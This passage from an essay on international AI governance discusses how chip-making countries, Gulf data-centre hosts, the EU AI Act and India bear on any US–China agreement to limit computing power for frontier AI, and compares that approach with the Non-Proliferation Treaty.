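An agreement to limit computing power would probably need the cooperation of some of these countries, which could make it work or undermine it without building a leading model themselves. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea produce most of those chips and much of the memory used with them. Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan signed the San Francisco Declaration. The Gulf states have the money and energy to host large data centres, so a limit that applied only in the United States and China would send some of the training there.

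The European Union has a market that American and Chinese companies both want. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess serious risks if they sell them in Europe, wherever the developers are based. This gives Europe a say over tests and reporting without needing agreement from Washington or Beijing. It has much less say over models that companies use only internally, which may be the most dangerous ones if AI is doing the research. India also has an enormous number of potential users, and the United States and China both want those users to adopt their technology.

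Third countries would also bring interests that the two leaders may neglect. A catastrophe would kill their citizens too, and either superpower could use a large lead in AI against them, so small countries have good reason to want limits on whichever one wins. Two governments that feared only each other might agree to share the advantages and leave everyone else unprotected.

Including more governments means that more of them can refuse. If each party had a 90% chance of accepting a text, independently of the others, two would both accept it 81% of the time and ten would all accept it 35% of the time. In practice, the content of the text seems to have mattered more than the number of countries. At Bletchley, 28 countries agreed, including the United States and China, because the text committed them to so little. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement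 on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

The United States and China could set limits on frontier AI between themselves, and the countries that make chips or host data centres could then agree to enforce them, so not every country would have to sign everything. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began in a similar way, as Washington and Moscow had largely settled a draft before most of the world joined. But other governments would have to accept a limit on their own AI written by the two countries already ahead, which is the kind of freeze that China would refuse to accept from the United States.
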